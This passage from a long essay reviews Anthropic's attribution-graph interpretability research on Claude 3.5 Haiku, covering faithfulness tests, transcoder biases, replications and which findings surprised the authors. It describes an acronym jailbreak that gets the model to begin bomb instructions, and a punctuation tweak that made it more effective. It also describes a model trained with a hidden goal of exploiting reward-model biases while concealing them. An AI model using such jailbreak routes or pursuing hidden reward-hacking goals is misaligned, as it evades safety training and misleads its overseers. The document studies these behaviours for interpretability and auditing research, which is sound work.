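The graphs also show only active features, so they can explain why a model did something more easily than why it didn't. In one of Lindsey and colleagues' case studies, a user hid the word "bomb" in the initials of a phrase and asked how to make one. The model began to answer before it refused. The graph showed what produced the first words of the answer, but not why the refusal features had stayed inactive. Researchers can add an inactive feature to a graph if they already suspect it matters, but there are tens of millions to choose from. Lindsey and colleagues found the relevant features for the "can't answer" circuit by comparing a familiar name with an invented one.

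Supernodes hide a different kind of detail. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completed with "during" and found no feature that was active on all of them. Each "say during" feature was active on only some of the prompts, and the features became narrower as the transcoder got larger. A supernode labelled "say during" would combine these features into a unit that the transcoder does not contain.

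The labels can be wrong too. The researchers at first mistook a "_6 + _9" feature for a "sum = _5" feature because they looked only at sample passages, where the next token often ended in 5. Operand plots revealed the mistake. No such plot exists for features like "known answer" or "harmful request", and Ameisen and colleagues expect these labels to hide many finer distinctions.

Lindsey and colleagues had not applied the method to prompts longer than about a hundred tokens. Each graph also explains only one output token. If a model reasons over several paragraphs, it may not be clear which token to trace.

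### Two kinds of match with the original model

The local replacement model matches Claude 3.5 Haiku exactly by construction, because error nodes supply whatever the transcoder misses, so the match is not evidence that the graph is right. Even a transcoder that always produced zero would give an exact match, but the error nodes would then contain the entire output of the MLP layers, and the graph would explain none of it.

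The full replacement model has no error nodes to correct it, so its accuracy shows how well it can reproduce the original model on its own. Ameisen and colleagues measured the 50% match on the 18-layer model using only tokens that the original predicted correctly with less than 80% confidence, so the match on ordinary text would probably be higher. The test is also strict, because one bad error anywhere in the network can change the answer.

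That figure does not apply to Claude 3.5 Haiku. The 18-layer model's transcoder had a reconstruction error of about 11.5%, roughly half of Haiku's 21.7%, so a full replacement of Haiku may well have matched it less often.

### What the interventions can show

Interventions change the original model, so they are better evidence than either kind of match. But some of their results are settled in advance. Suppose researchers multiply the activation of a source feature s by M and end the intervention at the layer where a target feature t reads the residual stream. In constrained patching with frozen attention patterns, and leaving aside normalisation,

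change in t's pre-activation = (M − 1) × A(s→t)

where A(s→t) is the edge in the graph. In the invented example from the first section, the edge from "Dallas" to "Texas" was 2.0 and the pre-activation of "Texas" was 2.5. Setting "Dallas" to −2 times its value changes this by −3 × 2.0 = −6.0, which takes it to −3.5 and turns "Texas" off. The experiment has simply repeated the calculation that produced the edge.

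After the intervention ends, the later MLP layers compute freely, so the graph can turn out to be wrong. Lindsey and colleagues say that mechanisms missing from the graph could overwhelm a direct effect, or that an indirect effect the graph predicts might not exist in the original model. Changes in the final output depend on these later layers, and anyone can read those changes without relying on feature labels.

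The most convincing interventions produce a specific new answer, because many kinds of damage could stop a model from saying "Austin" but few would make it say "Sacramento".

The researchers fixed their labels and supernodes in advance, but Ameisen and colleagues chose the intervention strengths by experiment. They also typically tried ending an intervention at different layers and used the layer with the largest effect. The size of an effect is therefore less informative than its direction or the particular word the model produced.

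The need for such large strengths is a reason for caution. If a supernode contained a whole mechanism, setting it to zero should remove the mechanism's effect, but often it doesn't. In one of Ameisen and colleagues' examples, which uses the acronym "DAG" for the invented National Digital Analytics Group, reversing the sign of the "say _A" supernode barely affected the answer, but setting it to −5 times its value had a clear effect. That supernode contained one feature, compared with six in "say D_".

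A large intervention may therefore make up for features the researchers failed to include. As with the known-answer features, its effect is better evidence that the features can control a behaviour than that they normally control it.

Freezing attention during an experiment can also change whether a feature appears to matter. In the "bomb" example, the model wrote one sentence of instructions and then began its refusal with "However". Lindsey and colleagues set the features for the start of a new sentence to zero. With attention frozen, the model still refused but left out "However". When they let the attention patterns respond, the model kept giving instructions.

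Lindsey and colleagues say that clear failures were uncommon in their case studies, but they do not give a count. In one such failure, the "unknown name" features did not make the model refuse.

### Measuring mechanistic faithfulness

Mechanistic faithfulness is how far the replacement model reaches its outputs by the same steps as the original model. Ameisen and colleagues tested it more systematically than the case studies could.

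In one test, researchers switched off each feature in the graphs for 20 prompts, one at a time, and measured how much later features changed in the original model. The Spearman correlation between these changes and the influence predicted by the graphs was 0.72, where 1 would mean that both rank the effects in the same order. A feature's influence in the graph was also a better predictor of its effect on the output than its activation or its direct edge to the output.

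This is fairly good agreement, but the test ignored whether an effect was positive or negative, and some of the agreement must have been automatic because the researchers used constrained patching. A later study, *DifFRACT* (2026), applied a similar test to three image generators and found median correlations between 0.57 and 0.69, so the result for language models does not seem unusual.

The researchers also made the same small change to the local replacement model and the original model, for instance by altering a feature in an early layer, and compared how the two responded at each later layer. One layer after the change, the responses had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 and a normalised squared error of about 0.4. Both measures got considerably worse over further layers, and the sizes of the responses diverged more than their directions. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that the frozen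 normalisation denominators are partly responsible.

Larger transcoders reconstructed the MLP outputs more accurately than smaller ones, but their responses to changes were slightly less faithful to the original model. A transcoder that copies the model's outputs more accurately does not necessarily compute them in the same way. Ameisen and colleagues conclude that their circuits may be accurate at a very coarse level, with substantial room for improvement.

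These results are most worrying for long paths, where a chain of features spans many layers. A graph's prediction for the end of such a chain is unreliable until someone tests it in the original model, so the swaps in the Dallas and antonym examples deserve more weight than the graphs that led to them.

### Can the transcoder hide a step?

Cross-layer transcoders shorten paths, which Ameisen and colleagues count as one of their main advantages. For the Copenhagen analogy, the average path length was 2.3 with a cross-layer transcoder and 3.7 with per-layer transcoders. But the longer graph showed Copenhagen and Denmark features activating each other in turn, which the shorter one does not show. The researchers acknowledge that if the original model also does this, the shorter graph is unfaithful.

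*Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*, a February 2026 post by Georg Lange and others, argues that this is a general risk. The researchers built a tiny network by hand to calculate

(a XOR b) AND (c XOR d)

where XOR is true when exactly one of its two inputs is true. The first layer tests the two pairs, and the second layer checks whether both tests succeeded. When they trained a cross-layer transcoder on all 16 possible inputs, it reproduced the network's outputs perfectly but never activated a feature in the second layer. Eight features in the first layer acted as a lookup table and wrote the final answer directly. A researcher who relied on this transcoder would conclude that the network had one step instead of two.

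The researchers blame the sparsity penalty, which depends on the combined length of all of a feature's output vectors. This length grows slowly as the feature writes to more layers. If a feature writes a vector of length 1 to each of four layers, the combined length is √(1 + 1 + 1 + 1) = 2. Four separate features, each writing a vector of length 1 to one layer, would have a total length of 4. With equal activations, the single feature's penalty is at most half that of the four together, so training favours it even if the original model did the work in stages.

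There is some evidence of this in real language models. In GPT-2 small, the first layer of the cross-layer transcoder often had more than three times as many active features as later layers, while per-layer transcoders had similar numbers throughout. In Gemma 2 2B, nearly all the contributions to the most likely output came from the first two layers of the cross-layer transcoder, while with per-layer transcoders the contributions built up evenly across layers. The researchers call this evidence indirect because nobody knows the true circuits in these models. Even a faithful cross-layer transcoder should use early layers more, since it is designed to represent a repeated feature only once.

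One reader commented that they cared about unfaithful circuits only if these led to wrong predictions on unfamiliar inputs, and suggested testing the tiny network on inputs other than true and false. Lange liked the idea but replied that two circuits can give the same output for every input and still work differently, as two methods of multiplication do. Another reader had tried penalising each layer's output vectors separately in transcoders for Qwen 3. This made little difference to how active features were spread across layers, which suggests that the penalty is not the only cause.

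If the transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku had this bias, it would tend to hide intermediate steps rather than invent them. The "Texas" step appeared anyway, and the swaps support it independently. The shortcut from "Dallas" to "say Austin" is more doubtful, because a transcoder that skipped a step would produce the same shortcut. However, in their joint write-up with other groups, Lindsey and colleagues report a similar shortcut in Gemma 2 2B, for which the public tools first used per-layer transcoders. The shortcut is therefore probably not just a product of cross-layer connections.

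### What other groups reproduced

In 2025, Anthropic released a free code library called Circuit Tracer. People can use it without running any software on Neuronpedia, a website for exploring features, and they had made over 7,000 graphs there by the time of the joint write-up. EleutherAI released a separate library, and *CLT-Forge* (2026) provides another for training cross-layer transcoders and making graphs from them.

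According to Lindsey and colleagues, these groups reproduced many of the original findings and generally got sensible graphs, though some parts were uninterpretable. In Gemma 2 2B, "Texas" features again came before "say Austin" features. The groups also found new mechanisms. For example, Llama 3.2 1B has features for where a clause ends, and changing them alters how the model continues an ambiguous phrase such as "Because the suspect changed the file".

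Most of this work uses small models, partly because the method takes a lot of compute. Ameisen and colleagues estimate that training a cross-layer transcoder for Gemma 2 2B would take about 210 hours on an H100, a powerful AI chip, and that training a larger one for the 9-billion-parameter version would take about 3,844 hours. The replications therefore show that the method works for other researchers and on other models, but they can't confirm the graphs for Claude 3.5 Haiku.

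Goodfire, an interpretability company, replicated the method on a task that researchers had already studied by other means, in which GPT-2 completes "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17" with a number larger than 11. Goodfire found features that helped to do this, which supports the method. But many were active only for a narrow range of years, whereas the earlier research had found a more general mechanism. One feature promoted even numbers after an odd year, which has no obvious use in this task. Goodfire suggests that sparse replacement models may divide up a computation differently from the original model.

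The same issue affects addition. Lindsey and colleagues say that transcoders can "shatter" geometric structure, because training rewards them for preserving information but not its geometric shape. If a model represents numbers on a helix, a transcoder may turn this into many separate lookup-table features. These features can still predict the right answers and respond to interventions, but they would describe the overall algorithm poorly. This is harder to notice in a graph of a single prompt, because the graph records one run of a computation and not the general rule behind it.

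The groups also found it hard to improve transcoders by making the replacement model's output more accurate. In one experiment on GPT-2, extra training reduced the difference between the replacement model's predictions and the original model's from 0.33 to 0.20 on a standard measure, but the graphs' replacement score fell slightly, from 0.723 to 0.705.

### Later methods

Anthropic's first major extension, in July 2025, addressed attention. Before normalising its weights, an attention head gives each earlier token a score, which depends on the residual stream at the current token and at the earlier one. Kamath and colleagues write each residual stream as a sum of features, so that the score becomes a sum over pairs:

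score = sum over pairs (i, j) of aᵢ × bⱼ × (vᵢ · W vⱼ) + bias and error terms

Here aᵢ is the activation of feature i at the current token, bⱼ is the activation of feature j at the earlier token, vᵢ and vⱼ are the features' vectors, and W is a matrix that belongs to the head. If a term is large, its pair of features made the head attend to the earlier token.

On the "Aunt Sally" prompt, the heads that copied the name were responding partly to names in general and partly to names of aunts and uncles. When the researchers stopped these heads from detecting the "name of aunt or uncle" features at "Sally", the model suggested other typical names for aunts. On the multiple-choice question, some heads attended to "correct answer" features, and moving those features to a wrong option could change the model's choice. The same method filled in the missing attention step in the antonym circuit.

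To do this, they replaced the transcoders with sparse autoencoders at every layer, because error nodes made up too much of the graph with the alternatives they tried. This makes effects through MLP layers nonlinear, so those edges may be harder to interpret or hold only for that prompt. The method also doesn't automatically show why a head ignored other tokens, even though tokens compete for its attention.

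Researchers outside Anthropic are working on the same gap. In *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026) break attention scores into a few interpretable components. The OpenMOSS team at Fudan University replaces both attention and MLP layers with interpretable parts. Neuronpedia's *Circuit Tracing with Interpretable Attention* offers graphs of this kind for Qwen3-1.7B.

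Other researchers want to do without transcoders. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* finds that plain MLP neurons are as sparse a basis for circuits as the features of sparse autoencoders. Ameisen and colleagues had found cross-layer transcoders clearly better than neurons, but the two studies used different comparisons. OpenAI has trained weight-sparse transformers, in which most connections are zero from the start, to make the model itself easier to read. Neuronpedia hosts a viewer for one of them.

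Attribution graphs have spread beyond text. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) applies them to models that take images as input, using per-layer transcoders and relying on human experts to pick out the final circuit. *DifFRACT* applies them to image generators, where computing one graph on a single chip took 23 to 46 minutes on average, depending on the model.

As of late 2026, attribution graphs are one research tool among several, not a standard safety test. Anthropic experimented with them in its alignment assessment of Claude Opus 4.6, alongside other interpretability methods. Lindsey and colleagues warned in 2025 that finding no problem in an audit of this kind would be only very modest evidence that a model was safe, because the method could easily miss the important computation. They also called the method a stepping stone and expected to replace it with something significantly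 different. Much of Anthropic's later work takes other approaches, such as the natural language autoencoders its researchers tried on the carrot couplet.

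## Which findings surprised the authors, and which did they expect?

Lindsey and colleagues ask whether their case studies revealed mechanisms that they would not have guessed in advance. They answer yes, but call the answer subjective because they did not formally preregister hypotheses (record them before the experiments) or make a blinded comparison, for example by asking people who had not seen the graphs to guess the mechanisms. So the only evidence of what the researchers expected is what they said afterwards.

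The table compares their statements about the five findings with what other researchers had already published.

| Finding | What the authors said they expected | What they said surprised them | What others had published |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rhymes chosen in advance | Improvisation | Features for planned words | Look-ahead in a chess-playing network, and some decoding of later tokens and topics in language models |
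| Addition by parallel paths | No stated expectation | The overall structure, the breadth of the lookup-table features and the storage of intermediate sums | Parallel heuristics for size and last digit in open models |
| Features shared between languages | No stated expectation | Nothing reported | Shared neurons, features and representations in several models |
| Declining by default | Famous names would suppress "unknown name" features | General known-answer features (paper), the default itself (company post) | General features for known and unknown names in Gemma 2 |
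| Inaccurate account of addition | No stated expectation | Nothing reported | Written reasoning that omits what influenced the answer |

The paper reports surprises for three of the five findings. For two of these three, addition and declining to answer, other researchers had already published much of what surprised the team.

### Did they expect the model to improvise?

According to the paper, the researchers began by looking for evidence of improvisation and did not suspect that the model had planning features until they saw them. Anthropic's post for general readers says instead that they "had set out to show that the model didn't plan ahead". That would mean they had already thought of planning and wanted to rule it out, whereas in the paper they had a different mechanism in mind. Later, the post gives an account closer to the paper's, in which the team guessed that Claude wrote word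 by word without much forethought until the end of the line.

Press coverage mostly repeated the stronger version. Perrigo reported in TIME, in *How This Tool Could Decode AI’s Inner Mysteries*, that the scientists had expected Claude to look for a rhyme only when it reached the end of the line, and were surprised to find it planning ahead. VentureBeat also wrote that the planning surprised Anthropic's researchers, but quoted Joshua Batson, one of the paper's authors, as saying that before the research he "would have guessed the model is thinking ahead in various contexts". He considered the couplet the most compelling evidence yet for something he already thought likely.

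A member of the team gave a similar account on the forum LessWrong, in response to a reader of Anthropic's post who found it "shocking" that the researchers had not expected planning. The reader thought that models since at least GPT-2 had written verse too well not to be planning. The team member replied that the researchers had not doubted that models plan in general. For poetry, they had considered several hypotheses, including something they had not thought of, and planning had not obviously been the best one.

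These statements are compatible if the surprise was about a particular mechanism. A researcher could believe that language models look ahead and still not expect a model to activate "rabbit" at a newline and then write towards it. In that case, the post's phrase about setting out to disprove planning is an exaggeration.

IBM's *Anthropic's microscope cracks open the AI black box* quotes a researcher as writing "in the paper" that "That kind of planning isn't what we expected to see". The sentence does not appear in the paper, so it should not count as evidence that the planning result surprised the authors.

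Unlike the reader who found the planning result obvious, a commenter in a Hacker News discussion of Anthropic's post argued that a model cannot plan because it has nowhere to put a plan and no memory after it outputs a token. Hacker News is a forum popular with programmers. The argument overlooks the activations at earlier tokens, which the model can still access through attention and where the researchers found the planned words.

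Researchers in the field had some reason to expect planning in language models, though Lindsey and colleagues describe the existing evidence as relatively limited. They cite a study that found no evidence of planning in small models and only tentative signs that larger models look further ahead. They also cite work showing that newlines between paragraphs contain information about the topic of the next paragraph. A researcher who knew this work could reasonably have looked for planning at the newline in a couplet.

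The researchers also say that even if they had guessed that a planned "rabbit" influences the next line, they would not have guessed that it does so through features for comparison phrases that end in a noun.

### What was unexpected about addition?

The paper reports three surprises about how the model adds numbers: the overall structure of the circuits, how general the lookup-table features are, and how the model stores intermediate sums. These findings differ in how new they were to other researchers and how well the evidence supports them.

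The overall structure of the addition circuit was the least new finding. Ameisen and colleagues say that their findings "broadly agree" with studies in which models add using parallel heuristics for size and last digit, and that part of their result "replicated a view" of the model as using heuristics. They borrowed operand plots from Nikankin and colleagues, so they knew that work by the time they labelled the features. They describe Kantamneni and Tegmark's study of the Clock algorithm as concurrent with their own.

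Neither paper says when the team first saw the two paths. The researchers may have been surprised before they read the other studies, or surprised that Claude 3.5 Haiku worked the same way as the open models. Either surprise would be real without making the structure a new discovery.

The lookup step was a newer finding, though Ameisen and colleagues describe the lookup-table features as a consequence of the architecture. Anyone who had first worked through the parallelogram constraint would have known to look for an intermediate step, but could not have predicted from the constraint alone that the step would resemble a table of one-digit sums.

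The strongest example of a finding that was both surprising and new is the range of contexts in which the lookup-table features were active. Lindsey and colleagues say they were "quite surprised" by this range, which they noticed while reading passages that activated the "_6 + _9" feature. Someone testing hypotheses would have found this only if they already suspected that a model uses the same feature to add 36 and 59 and to predict the year of a volume of *Polymer*.

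However, the discovery required only a feature specific enough to interpret and a collection of passages in which it was active. The researchers made the attribution graph for the citation afterwards, to see how the addition features contributed to the year. Researchers using sparse autoencoders might have noticed the same thing. The finding therefore supports learning features without deciding in advance what they should represent, more than it supports tracing the connections between them.

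The third surprise, the storage of intermediate sums, has less evidence behind it. The researchers present the graph for "(4 + 5) * 3" only as suggestive.

Readers in the LessWrong discussion of Anthropic's post picked out other details. One was surprised that some models compute the last digit mostly in base 10 even when each number is a single token. These models don't receive the digits separately, so they don't have to work in base 10. Zhou and colleagues had already reported waves with a period of 10 in GPT-2-XL, so this too surprised the reader more than it surprised researchers in the field.

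### Which part of the refusal circuit did they predict?

In their work on hallucination, Lindsey and colleagues expected features for famous people, such as Michael Jordan, to inhibit the "unknown name" features, but they did not expect to find general-purpose known-answer features that are active for many different people and things.

Without general features, each famous name would need its own connections to the features for declining to answer. The researchers had guessed the direction of the effect but not that it passed through a shared intermediate step.

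Lindsey and colleagues did not anticipate that the features would work across several types of name. Ferrando and colleagues had searched specifically for features that did, and had published very similar ones for Gemma 2 four months earlier. Lindsey and colleagues acknowledge the overlap and say that they corroborate the earlier findings and add the circuit mechanisms behind them.

In its post, Anthropic calls it "counter-intuitive" that Claude declines to speculate by default and answers only when something inhibits this reluctance. That would surprise many users, who mostly see chatbots answer. The paper, however, does not list this default among its unexpected discoveries. The researchers started out expecting to find some circuit that prevents guessing, though not necessarily one that is on by default.

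The reader who commented on base 10 was also surprised that the model seemed to decide whether to answer based on how familiar the name was. The reader had expected a model to try to recall the answer first and to decline if it found only a low-confidence guess, and took the result as a sign that language models may be less able to reason about what they are about to say. That inference depends on the claim that the circuit responds to names rather than answers, which the Karpathy example leaves uncertain.

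### Findings that the paper does not call surprising

Lindsey and colleagues present the shared multilingual features as an extension of known results. They write that many researchers had already found shared representations, and that their own work illustrates the process "with higher fidelity, using more surgical interventions". Anthropic's post also mentions earlier hints of shared grammatical mechanisms in smaller models and calls the Claude result additional evidence.

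The press differed on how new the shared features were. VentureBeat called them "another key discovery". Perrigo wrote that the finding was not entirely new, since researchers had suspected it for years and earlier interpretability work had supported it. He reported that Chris Olah, an Anthropic co-founder and co-author of the paper, considered this the most detailed account yet of how this sharing happens inside a model, a claim about detail that matches the paper.

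But the result was not what one reader of Anthropic's post expected. The reader said on LessWrong that, as of summer 2024, the literature had overwhelmingly concluded that models use English as a kind of internal language and translate near the input and output, and wondered whether Claude 3.5 Haiku was different from the models others had studied. The paper describes the earlier evidence as conflicting, so the same finding could confirm one part of the literature and contradict another.

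Claude's inaccurate explanation of how it adds is also missing from the list of surprises. The researchers say only that they were curious whether Claude could describe its heuristics, so they asked, and they comment on its reply with "Apparently not!" Anthropic's post introduces the mismatch with the word "strikingly", which marks it as notable. Neither source records a prediction, so there is no basis for counting the finding as a surprise or a confirmation.

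The three examples of written reasoning are easier to classify, because Lindsey and colleagues say they analysed them with a clear guess about the result. Earlier studies had shown that written reasoning can be unfaithful by changing the prompt or the reasoning itself and observing the answer. Lindsey and colleagues instead tried to tell faithful from unfaithful reasoning by examining the activations on a single prompt. Here they used the graphs to test a hypothesis, although they later recommend them mainly for finding one.

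### A hidden goal that was always present

One of the paper's three main surprises came from outside these five findings. It concerns a variant of the model that Marks and colleagues had trained to have a hidden goal of exploiting biases in reward models, which score a language model's answers during training. Marks and colleagues first trained the variant on invented documents about a study of such biases, then rewarded it for behaviour that fitted some of the biases and penalised it for mentioning them.

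The variant learned more than the behaviours it was rewarded for. One bias in the documents was a preference for poems followed by a verse about the poem itself. Marks and colleagues never trained the variant to write such verses, but it wrote them more often as training on other biases continued.

Lindsey and colleagues assumed that the model would represent its goal only when the goal was relevant. To study this, they trained a separate transcoder with 10 million features, using only pretraining data. In ordinary text, one feature was active almost exclusively where the invented study or its biases came up. But when they gave the model 100 short questions and statements as user messages, the feature was active on all 100. Without the conversation format, it was active on only one, a request for a poem about a rainy day in Paris. Five other features that seemed related to the biases were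 active in 19% to 100% of the conversations, and in at most 3% of the texts without the format.

Suppressing the features also changed the model's replies. The probability of a verse about the poem fell from about 48% to about 12%. In a conversation about law schools, the share of replies ending with advice to call the emergency services fell from 42% to 6%, and the share ending with encouragement to vote fell from 56% to 0%, based on 50 samples each.

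The researchers suggest that fine-tuning tied the idea of the biases to the Assistant character because this was the simplest mechanism available. They conclude that the model is "thinking" about the biases whenever it acts as the Assistant. There is good evidence that the feature for the biases is constantly active in that role, but calling this "thinking" goes somewhat further. The feature may also have come to mark the Assistant's turn, in which case it would be active in every conversation, even when the model wasn't working out anything about the goal.

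The researchers were surprised by when the goal was active. They already knew what the goal was, because Marks and colleagues had put it in the model.

### The paper and the post list different surprises

Anthropic's post gives three examples of surprising results: the poem, the default refusal and a jailbreak (a prompt designed to get around a model's safety training). The paper's three main examples are the poem, the hidden goal and addition. The post also describes the hidden-goal study, but as a demonstration that such methods might help to audit models.

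The two accounts differ most clearly on the jailbreak, a prompt that hid the word "bomb" in the initials of a phrase. The post describes as surprising that the model recognised a dangerous request well before it managed to turn the conversation around. Lindsey and colleagues say they expected the general outline, in which a user tricks the model into starting a harmful reply and inertia keeps it going for a while. They did not anticipate the role of the "new sentence" features in letting the model refuse. From this role they predicted that asking the model not to use punctuation would delay its refusal, and the change did make the jailbreak somewhat more effective.

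The intended audience partly explains this. A commenter on Hacker News complained that Anthropic's post read like storytelling and treated the model as a person. One of the authors replied that the post was meant for non-technical readers and pointed to the two papers, about 150 pages in total, for the actual research. A short post has little room to explain that the researchers expected the general outline of a mechanism but were surprised by its details.

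Batson used a different standard in a talk at Stanford a few weeks after Lindsey and colleagues released their paper. He offered three lessons that "aren't obvious" to someone who uses a model without looking inside: models form abstract representations, do many things in parallel, and plan many tokens ahead. He contrasted these with three common claims, that models just match patterns from similar training examples, use only shallow heuristics, and work one word at a time. He called these claims myths, out of date or true only in a sense that misses the point.

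Specialists may expect a result that isn't obvious to outsiders. Abstraction is an example, because the paper presents the features shared across languages as consistent with earlier research. The talk corrects popular ideas about language models, whereas the paper's list describes what the researchers predicted.

### The case for exploring without a hypothesis

Lindsey and colleagues report their surprises as part of an argument for what they call bottom-up research, which assumes as little as possible about what a model is doing. The alternative is to guess a mechanism and test it, for example with a linear probe. They accept that simpler tools may be enough once someone has the right hypothesis, but they expect that finding it will often be the hardest part and will get harder as models grow more capable.

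In the Dallas question, the word "capital" was obviously important, but the authors would not have guessed that the model needed a separate step for saying the name of a capital. When they studied refusals, they found that features for harmful requests were distinct from features for refusing, and that two groups of refusal features competed. A researcher testing a single idea about "refusal" could easily have treated all of these as one thing.

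They also argue that testing one hypothesis can make researchers stop too early. The Dallas graph contained both a two-step route and a shortcut, and someone looking for either one might have found it and stopped there. The same could have happened with the hidden-goal model, which answered "Chocolate" when a user asked for the best soup ingredient, because one of the reward-model biases favoured chocolate in recipes. Features for these biases contributed to the answer, but stronger routes bypassed them. Suppressing the bias features at −3 times their value raised "Vegetables" from 11% to 38% and made it the top answer. That result alone could have suggested that the hidden goal fully explained the original answer.

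The last part of the argument is about time. Lindsey and colleagues note that the difficulty of guessing and the difficulty of testing multiply. If each guess has the same probability q of being right and takes c hours to test, then on average

expected time = c / q

As a hypothetical example, if one guess in ten were right and each test took 20 hours, finding the mechanism would take 200 hours on average. Some tests are quick, but others need their own data. The authors say that looking for planned rhymes with probes might require collecting poems written by the model and training classifiers to predict each line's last word. Closely related representations, such as "say Austin" and "say a capital", could also be hard to separate.

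The authors acknowledge that researchers can find some details by trying every possibility. With 30 layers and a 20-token prompt, for instance, there are 600 places where a computation might happen, and a computer can test them all. If the mechanism depends on a pair of places, there are 179,700 pairs to test, and testing larger groups quickly becomes impractical.

Attribution graphs shift most of the work to the beginning, when researchers train the transcoder. After that, Lindsey and colleagues say, a trained person can sometimes spot the key mechanisms in under ten minutes and usually has the overall picture within one or two hours, not counting the experiments to check it. These times apply when the method works. A researcher who guesses wrongly can guess again about the same behaviour, but studying an uninformative graph for longer may not help. The method saves the most time for someone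 who can choose among many prompts, and less for someone who has to explain a particular one.

### Could simpler tools have found the same things?

Anthropic concedes that other methods can analyse the problems in the case studies, and often have done so. How much this weakens the argument depends on whether the researchers who used those methods already knew what to look for.

After the Claude study described a mechanism for planning in verse, Maar and colleagues changed rhymes with steering vectors, and Ma and Rui decoded them with probes. Neither group needed a transcoder, but both were following up the mechanism the study had described. This order of events favours the authors, since it is what one would expect if the graph was useful for suggesting the hypothesis and simple tools are good at testing one.

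Addition and known names are better counterexamples, because earlier studies had already come close to the Claude results without an attribution graph. Nikankin and colleagues did so for addition using ordinary neurons, and Ferrando and colleagues did so for known names using sparse autoencoders. Sparse autoencoders are also a bottom-up method, since they learn features without being told what to find, so Ferrando and colleagues' study is evidence against the need for graphs but not against bottom-up methods in general.

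Exploratory methods can also miss structure. Researchers who use a transcoder don't need specific guesses about how a model adds, but they still assume that a collection of sparse features describes the computation well. Kantamneni and Tegmark started from how models represent numbers and found a helix, which separate features can obscure. Ameisen and colleagues leave open whether their features are the simplest way to divide up the calculation.

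The researchers also began the Claude studies with questions and rough guesses, though the graphs sometimes revealed an answer they had not guessed. In the poetry study, they chose a task in which the end of a line constrains its beginning, and guessed that the model would improvise. They found the circuit for declining to answer by comparing a famous name with an invented one, and they designed the language experiments around three parts that they thought they could swap.

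Technical readers disagreed about how much was new. In the LessWrong discussion of Anthropic's post, one wrote that the work contained very few new conceptual ideas and was mostly a triumph of engineering, computing power and painstaking manual analysis. The same reader thought the addition study gave a true insight into the model's algorithms. Another said the work felt closer than any before it to explaining the computations in a model, rather than describing interesting patterns in its activations. These opinions are compatible, since researchers can discover new facts about a model using a method that contains few new ideas.

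### How reliable are memories of being surprised?

People who know a result tend to overestimate how predictable it was, so the researchers may have forgotten some of their surprise. The team member who replied on LessWrong gave an example from earlier work at Anthropic, when the team found features that responded to the word "the" only in particular kinds of text. They first thought these were a bug and spent some time investigating before they understood why a model would have them, though the explanation seemed obvious in hindsight.

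The authors also had reasons to overstate their surprise. An unexpected result makes a better story, and here it supports the method they were introducing. "We" can also obscure differences among the paper's 27 authors. Batson's interview suggests that at least one of them found planning in general less surprising than the company's post implies.

The accounts may still be accurate despite both biases. The specific ones deserve more trust than the general ones because they separate what the team predicted from what it didn't. In the statement about famous names, for example, the researchers say they guessed one part of the circuit correctly and missed another. The general claim in Anthropic's post, "We were often surprised", is much harder to check.

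Future studies could settle this question with little extra work. Before tracing a prompt, the researchers could write down which mechanisms they consider plausible and how likely they think each one is. They could also have a second team study the same behaviour using only probes and other simple tools, then compare what each team found and how long it took. A reader of Anthropic's post hoped to see circuit tracing tried on hard auditing games, in which one group builds a model with a hidden property and others try to discover it. The hidden-goal model would have suited such a test if the people making the graphs had not known its goal.
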